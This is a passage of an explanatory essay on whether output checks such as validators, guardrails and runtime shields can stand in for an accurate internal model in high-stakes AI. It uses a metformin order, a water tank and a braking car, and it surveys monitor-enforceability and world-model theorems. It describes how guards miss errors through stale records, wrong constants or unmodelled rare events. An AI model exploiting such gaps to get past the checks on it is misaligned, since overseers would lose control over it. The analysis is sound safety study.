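# Whether output constraints can substitute for an accurate internal model in high-stakes AI

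## What output constraints and internal models are

An AI system is high-stakes when its mistakes can injure people, deprive them of money or liberty, or do other damage that is hard to undo. Examples include software that orders drugs, drives a car or drafts a court filing. Engineers can make such a system safer with output constraints, which check what it produces, tie it to trusted records or block what looks dangerous. They can also try to give the system an accurate internal model of its domain, so that it makes fewer dangerous proposals in the first place. Output constraints are usually easier to build. A rule about drug doses takes an afternoon to write, but nobody can simply read the billions of learned numbers in a large neural network to find out what it has got right about pharmacology. So it matters a good deal how far output constraints can substitute for an accurate internal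 model.

### The software around the model

Many of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The software that supplies the model's inputs and handles its outputs is the *wrapper*, which the industry often calls a harness. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The wrapper is the program on the other side, which reads each slip, carries out the request and decides what information goes back in. A wrapper can be very large. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines and did not include the model itself. Researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and UCL in London estimated that 98.4% of that code is infrastructure around one simple loop, in which the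 model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

An *output constraint* is anything outside the model that checks, grounds, alters or blocks what the model produces. The simplest kind is a *validator*, which accepts or rejects an output against a stated rule or reference. For example, it might require that a dose field hold a number or that a cited case exist in the court's database. In *retrieval*, software around the model fetches documents or records and adds them to the model's input before it answers, so that it draws on them rather than on what it learned in training. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that this leaves little room for stray content from the training data, though the model may still misread the supplied material.

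A *guardrail* is a check that runs while the system is in use and can block or change an output or an action. Symbolic guardrails are ordinary program logic, such as a line of code that stops any bank transfer above a limit. They behave the same way every time but cover only what somebody thought to write down. Neural guardrails rely on a trained model, such as a second language model that judges whether each proposed transfer looks like fraud. They can react to a danger nobody listed, but they also make errors of judgement. For either kind, the *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the guardrail lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

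Automotive and aircraft engineers use an older term, *guard*, for a component that monitors another at runtime and can override it. A *shield* is a type of guard built from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. It permits only actions after which the rule can still be satisfied.

### What a model has to be right about

An *internal model* is what a system represents, explicitly or in its learned weights, about how its domain works and what state it is in. Examples include the table of squares in a chess program and any stable knowledge of anatomy that a neural network has absorbed from textbooks. Most of the literature uses the term "world model", often loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and much else.

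Zhu's own framework, which is standard in the study of sequential decisions, separates two parts of an internal model. At time *t* the world is in a state *s*<sub>t</sub>, and an action *a*<sub>t</sub> moves it to a new state with probability *p*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *e*), where *e* is the particular environment. The agent does not see the state. It gets an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>, which depends on the state but may reveal only part of it. To act well, the agent needs some grasp of how states in the domain change (the *domain model*) and an estimate of the current state (the *local model*). Having one does not guarantee having the other, as with a pharmacologist who has an excellent domain model but no local model of a patient whose chart she has never seen.

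An internal model is "accurate" here if it is right about what the task depends on, even if it is incomplete. In Zhu's example, a model of the atmosphere captures what matters for forecasting the weather and leaves out the rest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who holds AI models to a high standard, agrees in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that such models need not be complete to be useful, but do need to be trustworthy. But what a task depends on can change from case to case, and the change may go unnoticed.

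### A metformin order

Suppose an AI assistant in a clinic drafts a repeat prescription of metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day, for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The patient has been on the drug for some time (a new patient would normally start at 500 mg twice a day). The wrapper runs three validators. The format check finds a known drug, a number, a unit and a frequency. The maximum-dose check compares the daily total of 2,000 mg with the 2,550 mg limit on the current US label, A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2026). The allergy check finds no sensitivity to metformin on record, and the order goes to the pharmacy.

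The patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood, is 24 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The label forbids metformin below 30. The kidneys clear much of the drug from the body, so when they fail it accumulates and can cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that has killed patients. None of the three validators malfunctioned, since the order had the property each one tested for.

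A fourth check, which rejects the order if the latest eGFR is below 30, would stop this order. The language model would be unchanged, but the wrapper would now contain a fact about how a drug behaves in the human body. That fact is a small piece of the domain model, a threshold without the mechanism behind it. The check would do nothing at an eGFR of 33, although the label's guidance for values between 30 and 45 is not to start metformin, and to weigh benefit against risk for patients already taking it.

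Most current wrappers, as Infobae describes them, manage permissions, tools and memory, and leave knowledge of the subject to the model. The kidney check, by contrast, is a step back towards the expert systems of the 1980s, in which engineers entered a specialist's knowledge rule by rule, and which failed in cases nobody had foreseen. The metformin label gives an idea of how many rules one drug can need. Besides setting the kidney threshold, it rules the drug out in metabolic acidosis, advises avoiding it in liver disease and suspending it while a surgical patient cannot eat or drink, and warns against heavy drinking. A program can look up some of these conditions in a database, but a patient's drinking may not be recorded in one.

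The same kidney check can fail if the patient's record is out of date. In this example, the latest eGFR on file is 52 and is ten months old, which meets the label's minimum of one test a year. Since then, the patient has had a scan at another hospital with injected contrast dye, which can abruptly reduce kidney function, and the true value is now 24. The check compares 52 with 30 and passes the order because the wrapper's local model is false, even though its part of the domain model is correct.

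A better rule would help up to a point. Under the drug's label, prescribers should stop metformin at the time of a contrast scan if the patient's eGFR is between 30 and 60, and retest 48 hours later. A programmer could add a fifth check that blocks metformin after such a scan until there is a new eGFR result. But this check also depends on a local fact, that a scan took place, which the clinic's record does not contain.

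### Three meanings of "substitute"

At minimum, output constraints should keep a stated rule from being broken. Given a current eGFR, the kidney check fully enforces the kidney rule, even if the language model knows nothing about kidneys. If the eGFR is out of date, the check enforces a similar but different rule: no metformin when the *recorded* eGFR is below 30. A check that reads records cannot enforce more than that by itself.

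Making the output correct requires more than blocking a bad order. When the check blocks the order, someone still has to choose another treatment for the patient's diabetes, because the check cannot choose one. An order can also pass every check described so far and still be a mistake, because nothing in the wrapper tests whether the patient has type 2 diabetes.

Constraints also have to leave a system useful. A wrapper that rejected every metformin order would never break the kidney rule, but it would be useless to a clinic. A rule that is too strict can also block helpful treatment, as the old US label for metformin did. Until 2016, the label based its kidney rule on blood creatinine alone. The FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, then required manufacturers to change the labelling to use eGFR, because that estimate also takes account of things like age and weight. Penn Medicine reported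 an analysis of survey data from 2007 to 2012 on patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60, for whom professional guidelines supported metformin but the FDA's labelling did not. Roughly half of them were taking it, and the researchers estimated that another 560,000 might do so if the FDA relaxed its recommendation. A validator that perfectly enforced the old label would have denied the drug to both groups.

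The present threshold of 30 is a cautious rule set where the evidence runs out. A researcher interviewed for *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, a page from NIDDK, the US institute for diabetes and kidney disease, explained that the published studies mostly cover patients between 30 and 60 and leave the question open below 30. A clinic has good reason to enforce the threshold, but whether an order complies with it doesn't settle what is best for the patient.

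### Guarding the component or assuring it

Safety engineers want *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that failures will stay below a stated rate, and a good record so far is not enough to provide it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on how to get assurance for systems with learned components, and say their own view is closer to the first.

The *dependability* perspective comes from the traditional engineering of critical systems. It requires the people who build and assess a system to understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how each hazard is controlled. A large neural network does not meet this standard, because its weights are learned from examples, nobody can analyse them as they would a design, and tests cover only a fraction of the situations it will face. Engineers therefore place minimal trust in the learned component and guard it from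 outside with something simpler that they do understand. The *trustworthiness* perspective holds that developers can gain some assurance in the learned component itself by developing, analysing, testing and restricting it in the right ways. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and treat them as ends of a spectrum.

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues for distrusting neural networks by comparing them to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, Worden argues, we know only that it works for those 120 pairs of numbers, because we have no theory of the program from which to infer anything about the next pair. Worden thinks a neural network is in the same position, since the only full theory of it is a list of its billions of weights.

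That objection goes too far. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the multiplications people will actually ask for, then 120 successes and no failures support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 2.5%. This inference needs no theory of the device. Medical boards similarly license doctors on their training, examinations and record, without a theory of their neurons. Worden allows that a driverless taxi with a better expected safety record than human drivers might be acceptable, but insists that the argument for it must cover the whole system, including an outer control with a veto. Part of the objection is still serious. A failure rate of 2.5% is far too high for drug orders, showing by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million takes millions of tests, and the inference holds only while use resembles the tests.

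Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the dependability perspective still requires an accurate model of whatever bears on safety, but in a part of the system that engineers can vouch for. A guard on a self-driving car works by simulating each proposed manoeuvre against a model of the road and the traffic. If that model comes from the car's learned perception system, the guard is subject to every error in it. Engineers must therefore either assure that model or give the guard another one that they can assure. Automatic emergency braking takes the second approach, using little more than a radar and the physics of stopping. The same choice arises with the metformin wrapper. A kidney check that reads the patient's eGFR from the laboratory's database has its own source, but one that gets the eGFR from the language model will pass any order for which the model makes up a healthy number.

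### Marcus's claim

Marcus and others hold that no amount of outside checking makes up for a missing model. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued that AI systems must represent and reason over detailed, structured internal models of the external world, or else "we won't be able to count on them", especially when circumstances differ from the training data. One of his examples was GPT-2, a language model of the time. It was told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them. When asked where the clothes were, it answered that they were at "my mom's house". Marcus put the argument more briefly in *the ai bubble is all over now baby*: "Without world models. you cannot achieve reliability."

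The 2025 essay on robust models uses chess as evidence. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen may not jump over a knight, then moved a queen over a knight in a game. This is a good example because it distinguishes reciting a rule from tracking a board. But it concerns models from the first half of 2025, and it cannot establish the essay's much broader claim that language models never form a proper model of anything.

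In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus credits the success of Claude Code to the conventional program logic wrapped around its language model, including one component with 486 branch points. In an interview that Infobae reported in November 2026, Marcus accused AI companies of relying on such programming since late 2023 without admitting it. But in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus warns that combining neural networks with symbolic code is "not a panacea" and only a starting point, because knowledge, reasoning and world models still have to follow.

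There are two claims here. The first is that a reliable system needs an accurate model of what its task depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby would agree, and so would Worden, who wants the guardrail itself to contain a world model that covers people and societies as well as physics. The second is that the model must be explicit. Marcus, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, asks for structured, directly retrievable knowledge about time, space, causality, people and objects, and dismisses AI researcher Yann LeCun's learned world models as another opaque network.

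The second claim has prominent opponents. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", because in Sutton's view general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming built-in human knowledge. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself inside a network trained on enough video, simulation and text. If they are right, a system could have an accurate internal model that nobody wrote down. Such a system would satisfy the first claim and refute the second, but dependability engineers would still need a way to confirm that the model is there.

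Marcus's definition of a world model is more compatible with output constraints than the slogan is. Under his definition, an ordinary database is a world model if it is persistent, stable and updatable. Being up to date is desirable but not required. The clinic's table of eGFR values therefore counts as part of a world model, even on the day of the metformin order, when the relevant value was ten months old and wrong.

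## What theorems say about who needs the model

Marcus argues from experience with systems that lack a world model. Computer scientists have also proved theorems that bear on his claim, some about the check outside a system and some about the system itself. It is easy to read too much into these theorems, because each holds under stated assumptions that tend to be hard to meet in a clinic or a car.

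### What a runtime check can enforce

Operating systems have long used monitors that halt a program just before it does something forbidden. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules such a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps taken so far and can only halt the program.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. Nothing later in a run may undo a violation, because the program might stop at any moment and leave the violation in place. And a violation must show after finitely many steps, or the monitor could never act on it. Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

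The kidney check in the metformin example enforces a safety property. It prevents an order from reaching the pharmacy while the recorded eGFR is below 30, an event that would happen at a definite moment. "Every patient eventually gets a suitable treatment" is not a safety property. However long a patient has waited, the treatment could still come tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider gives a commercial example of the same asymmetry. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

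Rules against leaking secrets fail for a different reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, but a monitor observes only the actual run.

A monitor that works by halting a program cannot enforce some safety properties either. Suppose the rule is that nobody waits more than 30 seconds for a shared resource. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so it cannot keep the wait under 30 seconds. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts program steps instead of seconds. The same problem arises wherever the world keeps changing after the software has stopped.

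A monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than its designers wanted, but it will then block some acceptable runs. Schneider mentions the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs, which corresponds to the clinic wrapper that rejects every metformin order.

Besides halting, many guardrails can drop a single action or add one of their own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors with these powers can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The monitor holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, and releases them once together they obey the rule. For example, a bank's rule might forbid taking money from one account without paying it into another. The monitor would hold back the withdrawal until the program also issued the deposit, then let both through.

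A monitor can pretend to take an action only if it can keep that action private. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot pretend to send an email, let the program react to the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. Actions whose effect depends on timing raise the same problem. High-stakes systems take many actions of both kinds; an infusion pump, for example, cannot deliver a dose provisionally.

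Even a simple rule that requires no prediction takes some knowledge of the system it governs. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "has read a file" and "has not". But it enforces the rule as intended only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

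### Why truth is different

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes that a patient's eGFR is 52, which is true before the contrast scan but false afterwards. A check that examines only this sentence must accept it both times or reject it both times, so it will be wrong once.

The argument applies to any check that sees only the output, however sophisticated. Whether an output *x* is true depends on both *x* and the state of the world *w*, but the check computes its verdict *M*(*x*) from *x* alone. If *x* is true in one possible state and false in another, *M*(*x*) cannot be right in both. At best, the check can guess by giving the verdict that is right in the more likely state.

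Engineers can give the check a reference *r*, such as the clinic's database, so that it computes *M*(*x*, *r*). This helps to the extent that the reference matches the actual state of the world. The same argument still applies to any two states of the world that leave the same entry in the database, such as the patient's state before and after a scan at another hospital. The kidney check could therefore enforce only a rule about the recorded eGFR.

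Some claims are exceptions, because the checker has access to everything they are about. Proofs are the clearest case. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a given security rule. A mechanical checker checks the proof before the program runs, and if the proof holds, nobody needs to trust the programmer or monitor the program afterwards. In cases like this, a small outside check fully replaces any understanding in the system that produced the output. Most high-stakes outputs, however, are about things the checker cannot fully access, such as patients, roads and court cases.

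### How a shield looks ahead

Schneider's monitor doesn't need a model of the environment because it can always halt the program in time, and halting never breaks the rule. Neither condition holds for a machine with momentum. When a car is about to go over a cliff, it may be too late for any available action to prevent it. A monitor for such a machine has to intervene earlier, and calculating how much earlier requires a model of how the environment responds.

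*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build such a monitor for an agent that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to keep the heating bill down. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

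The engineers first write the safety rule as an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state each second based on what happens. This automaton tracks the valve's position and how recently it changed. It enters an error state if the tank runs dry or overflows, or if the valve moves too soon.

They then write another automaton, the *abstraction*, to describe what the water can do. The abstraction has to be *conservative*, meaning it must allow everything the real tank can do, though it may also allow things that never happen. It gives the flows only as ranges and leaves out the heater. The safety rule doesn't depend on how the heater's energy use varies with the water level. Nobody knows that relationship exactly, so the agent has to learn it.

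A computer combines the two automata into a *safety game* between the environment and the controller. At each turn, the environment supplies an observation and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state while the environment is behaving as the abstraction allows. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

The next task is to find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The computer starts with every state that does not break the rule. It then removes any state in which the environment can make a move that leaves the controller no action leading to a remaining state. Each removal can make other states fail this test, so the computer repeats the step until there are no more states to remove.

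While the system runs, the shield tracks the current state of the game and permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice or replace unsafe choices after the agent makes them. The second method works even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and possibly none flow out. The level can then reach at most 99 litres from 93, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is an overflow. Once closed, the valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain out, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. A validator that checked only the current level would accept 94 litres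 as safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent cannot break the rule, however badly it has learned, as long as the abstraction is correct. The rule's automaton can reach its error state only after the real environment has done something the abstraction ruled out. The game counts this as a win for the controller, which enters a "paradise state" from which it can no longer lose. This is mathematically sensible, because nobody can expect a shield to work in environments its abstraction excludes. In practice, though, the guarantee ends as soon as the model turns out to be wrong.

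The condition covers measurements as well as physics. The shield gets the water level from a label such as "above 99 litres", and the proof assumes the label is correct. The room could flood if a burst pipe made the shield's domain model false or a stuck gauge made its local model false.

The shield provably interferes as little as its abstraction permits. It blocks an action only if allowing it would risk breaking the rule in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far. That environment may not be the real one. A cruder abstraction allows more such environments, so the shield blocks more actions that would have been harmless.

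### A cliff on a wet road

Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to explain why a shield must plan ahead. The shield's plan depends on the car's stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*a*) for a car travelling at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a*. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, with *a* = 8 m/s², that is 400/16, or 25 metres. A shield built on this figure lets the driver do anything until the car is 25 metres from the edge, and then brakes.

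On a wet road the tyres grip less, and the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car now needs 50 metres to stop, but the guard still brakes 25 metres from the edge. Over those 25 metres the square of the speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, so the car passes the edge at about 14 metres per second.

The guard's logic is correct and its speed and distance readings are exact, but one constant in its domain model is wrong. As a result, it treats every position between 50 and 25 metres from the edge as safe, when the car can no longer stop in time. The guard could detect the error as soon as it brakes, because the car slows at only half the expected rate, but by then it has 25 metres left and needs 50. The accident does not contradict the shielding theorem, because the environment had already departed from the abstraction when the car broke the safety rule.

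An error in the local model does similar damage. If the speedometer shows 20 metres per second when the true speed is 22, the car needs just over 30 metres to stop on the dry road, and goes over the edge at about 9 metres per second. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a true speed 10% above the reading makes the distance 21% longer.

The obvious remedy is to assume the worst. The table shows the result at 20 metres per second if the guard brakes fully until the car stops.

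| Deceleration the guard assumes | Guard brakes at | On the dry road (8 m/s²) | On the wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops at the edge | Goes over at 14 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | Stops 25 m short | Stops at the edge |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 200 m | Stops 175 m short | Stops 150 m short |

A guard that is always set for ice is safe on all three surfaces, but it would make the car unusable in a city. To be both safe and useful, the guard has to identify which surface the car is on, which requires a better local model.

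The car goes over the edge only if the agent and the guard are both wrong. An agent that recognised the wet road would have braked at 50 metres by itself, and the guard's mistake would have done no harm.

### Shields that learn their model

Often nobody can write the abstraction down in advance. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that builds one from the agent's experience. The software records sequences of actions and results, treats situations as the same state if they have led to the same results for long enough, and recomputes the shield as the data grow. If an action led to a crash in one place, the shield can then forbid it in similar places the agent has never visited.

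This approach gives up conservatism. When the learned model has no data on an action, the shield treats the action as safe, because otherwise the agent could never try anything new. Waga and colleagues prove a safety guarantee, but it requires the learned model to be a correct abstraction of the real system, and the engineers had no such abstraction at the start.

The shield reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven simulated environments, with 30 training runs in each. In a taxi simulation, the number fell from 8,723 to 38. In a small grid where a second robot moved at random, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. Controllers trained with the shield in that grid also did slightly worse in tests than those trained without it, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of episodes rather than 80%. These are good results for a simulator, where a crash does no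 harm, but the shield is much less attractive in a hospital because it needs data from accidents before it can prevent them.

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) used the agent's own learned world model as the shield's abstraction. The shield simulates several possible futures for each proposed action and blocks the action if too many of them end badly. The researchers acknowledge that this loses the formal guarantee. A shield with an inaccurate world model can label safe states unsafe and unsafe states safe, so they leave it switched off until the model has stopped improving quickly. The shield also misses any hazard that the agent's model omits, such as ice, which is a problem Bloomfield and Rushby raised about guards in general.

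A more careful approach puts the uncertainty into the abstraction. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples of what each action does in each state to compute an interval for the probability of every possible result. Suppose 100 test stops on some surface produced no skids. The best single estimate of the probability of a skid is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat skids as impossible. The 95% interval, however, runs from zero to about 3.6%.

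The shield then uses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. It starts with a budget, the highest acceptable probability of ever breaking the rule, and permits only choices that stay within that budget even in the worst case. The water tank's guarantee was that the rule would never be broken, whereas this one only limits the probability of breaking it. It holds with a stated confidence because the samples may have been misleading.

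Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in two versions of each of three simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With small and moderate samples, shields built on single estimates often missed the required level of safety, although agents using them earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement, but their agents earned less until more data had accumulated. In one version of the game Pacman, the smallest samples left such wide intervals that no shield could satisfy the requirement.

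Two assumptions remain. First, no number of samples can prove that something never happens, so the engineers must supply either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Second, the samples must come from the environment where the system will work. Ten thousand test stops in July would give a very narrow interval around the dry-road figure, but the guard would still brake at 25 metres on wet roads in November.

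### The good regulator theorem

In the cases so far, the guard has contained the model. An older argument is that anything that successfully controls a system must have a model of it. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem does not prove that control requires understanding, although people have cited it as proof ever since.

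In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which is a measure of how widely they are spread. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest regulator to achieve this minimum always gives the same response to the same state. They called this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

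Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that a fixed assignment of responses to states is poor evidence of a model. If one response works in every state, a regulator that always gives that response satisfies the theorem. For example, a lid keeps rain out of a barrel in all weather, but it is not a model of the weather.

The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because uniform outcomes need not be good. If a controller drives off the cliff every time, its outcomes have zero entropy. The regulator also responds directly to the state, so the theorem does not require it to predict what the system will do next, as a guard on a moving car must.

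### What general agents have to contain

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result much closer to what people wanted from the good regulator theorem. They consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the rules for how it changes stay fixed. They define a world model as the probabilities with which actions change the state, known to within a bounded error, which is the domain model in Zhu's framework.

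Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then reach another state", or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a long repair or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest achievable probability, where *δ* is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 60% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so it could be a neural network that nobody trained to predict anything.

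The proof shows how to extract an agent's world model from its choices between bets. Suppose a robot slips on 30% of its attempts to climb a ramp, and a researcher wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then slip at most *k* times in 100 attempts at the ramp, or press the right button and then slip more than *k* times in 100 attempts. The robot has to press a button before it tries the ramp, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

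With *k* = 10, a competent robot presses the right button, because 10 or fewer slips in 100 attempts would be very unlikely. With *k* = 50, it presses the left one. The researcher repeats the question for every *k* from 0 to 100 and finds that the choice switches at about 30, so the estimated chance of a slip is 30/100. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model without examining the robot's internals.

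An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that, if the true probability is *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the bound is about 0.07. For goals a hundred times as deep, it is about 0.007. It shrinks as the goals get longer even if the agent fails often, so no agent can be even moderately good at very long tasks of this kind without containing an accurate model.

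They also ran the extraction on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumption, because they failed completely on some goals. The extracted model still had a low average error, and the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

For agents that pursue many long goals, the result supports Marcus's claim that a reliable system needs an accurate model. It does not support his other claim, that the model must be explicit, because the model in the theorem is implicit in the agent's choices. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses this model to plan, or that any particular language model is competent enough for the theorem to apply. Experimenters have had to examine that last question separately.

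Richens and colleagues' theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. For such goals, they construct an optimal agent whose behaviour fits every possible value of the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover even a partial model from its choices. Roughly speaking, the agent only needs to rank its actions, which it can do without knowing the actual probabilities. The theorem also does not cover an agent with a single fixed goal, because the proof depends on asking the agent about a family of goals. A program that flags suspicious X-rays answers one question at a time and does not plan, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a world model.

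A short-sighted agent can still cause harm that unfolds over many steps. If the agent does not look ahead, a guard has to, so the guard needs the model.

### Rare dangers and hidden states

The error bound is loose for rare transitions, which matters for safety. If a transition has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, with *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1 as before, the permitted error is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent need not learn every rare transition. An agent can be highly competent by their definition and still have no representation of a skid that happens one time in a thousand.

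They suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans. In principle, a shield could get its abstraction this way. But a conservative abstraction must include everything that can happen, and the theorem's error bound does not distinguish rare events from impossible ones. With the same figures, an event with an extracted probability of zero could have a true probability of about 2%. Someone would have to add the missing dangers by hand, or assume a minimum probability as the designers of the robust shield do.

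The theorem also assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which doctors and drivers never do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both this assumption and the assumption that the agent never randomises. The extraction again works by bets, but the failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons achieves at least half of the best possible success rate while its choices give no information about the environment.

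Cifuentes also showed that if an agent doesn't randomise, a researcher can extract the model from its choices between just two sequences of steps. This requires far less from the agent than the original bet, which amounts to a choice among an enormous number of sequences.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, though it is hard to see how such an agent could have learned anything. Cifuentes explains that the goals set no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Only the opening bet requires knowledge, and to bet well on real states the agent must have the right probabilities, however it got them. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

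Another caveat, more important for deployed systems, is that the goals in the theorems concern the real states of the environment. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without containing a model of the world behind the observations. Suppose a clinic trains and scores its assistant on whether the *recorded* eGFR was above 30 for each metformin order. The assistant could get a perfect score without modeling anything about the patients beyond what the database contains, so the theorems give no assurance about the patient with the unrecorded scan.

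### How small the guard's model can be

The shielding theorem holds whatever the agent does. Engineers could connect the water tank's valve to a random-number generator, and with a correct shield in between, the tank would neither overflow nor run dry, though it would waste a lot of energy. So an agent can keep a stated rule without a model of its own, but the guard still needs one, as the wet road example shows.

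Relying on a guard is worthwhile because its model can be much smaller than the agent's. The tank's shield needs a few flow rates and a gauge. The brake guard needs one constant and two measurements, and real vehicle guards are not much more complicated. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and a very abstract version of the system, not on parts of the system irrelevant to the rule. By contrast, under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a general agent has to contain reasonable estimates for all the common transitions in its world, including those unrelated to safety. Engineers can test one braking constant on every kind of road surface, but they cannot test everything a general agent has learned that thoroughly.

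How small the guard's model can be depends on the rule. To enforce "never overflow", a guard needs to represent how water flows in and out. To enforce "never order metformin when the eGFR is below 30", it needs the threshold and a current blood test. To enforce "never order a treatment that is wrong for this patient", it would need to know the patient's other illnesses and drugs, the likely course of the disease and the alternative treatments. Its model would have to cover about as much medicine as the prescriber's, and the engineers would have to work out how to trust the guard's model instead of the prescriber's.

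## How errors combine when a checker is imperfect

A correct shield stops every violation of its rule, but most checkers miss some errors. A language model that reviews drug orders will overlook some bad ones, and a set of software tests will pass some programs that contain bugs. The number of errors that reach the user then depends on how often the model being checked is wrong, and on whether the checker tends to miss the mistakes that model tends to make.

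### The error rate after checking

Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of its outputs, and a checker has miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*. A share *em* of all outputs is wrong and gets through anyway. A share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) is correct and gets through. The error rate among released outputs is therefore

*em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant gets 10% of its drug orders wrong, and a checker misses 20% of the wrong orders and rejects 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 orders, 100 are wrong, and the checker misses 20 of them. It passes 855 of the 900 correct ones. The pharmacy receives 875 orders, 20 of which (2.3%) are wrong.

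If a weaker assistant gets half of 1,000 orders wrong, the same checker lets through 100 of the 500 wrong orders and 475 of the 500 correct ones, so 17.4% of the orders that reach the pharmacy are wrong. The checker also blocks 425 orders instead of 125, and a member of staff has to deal with each one.

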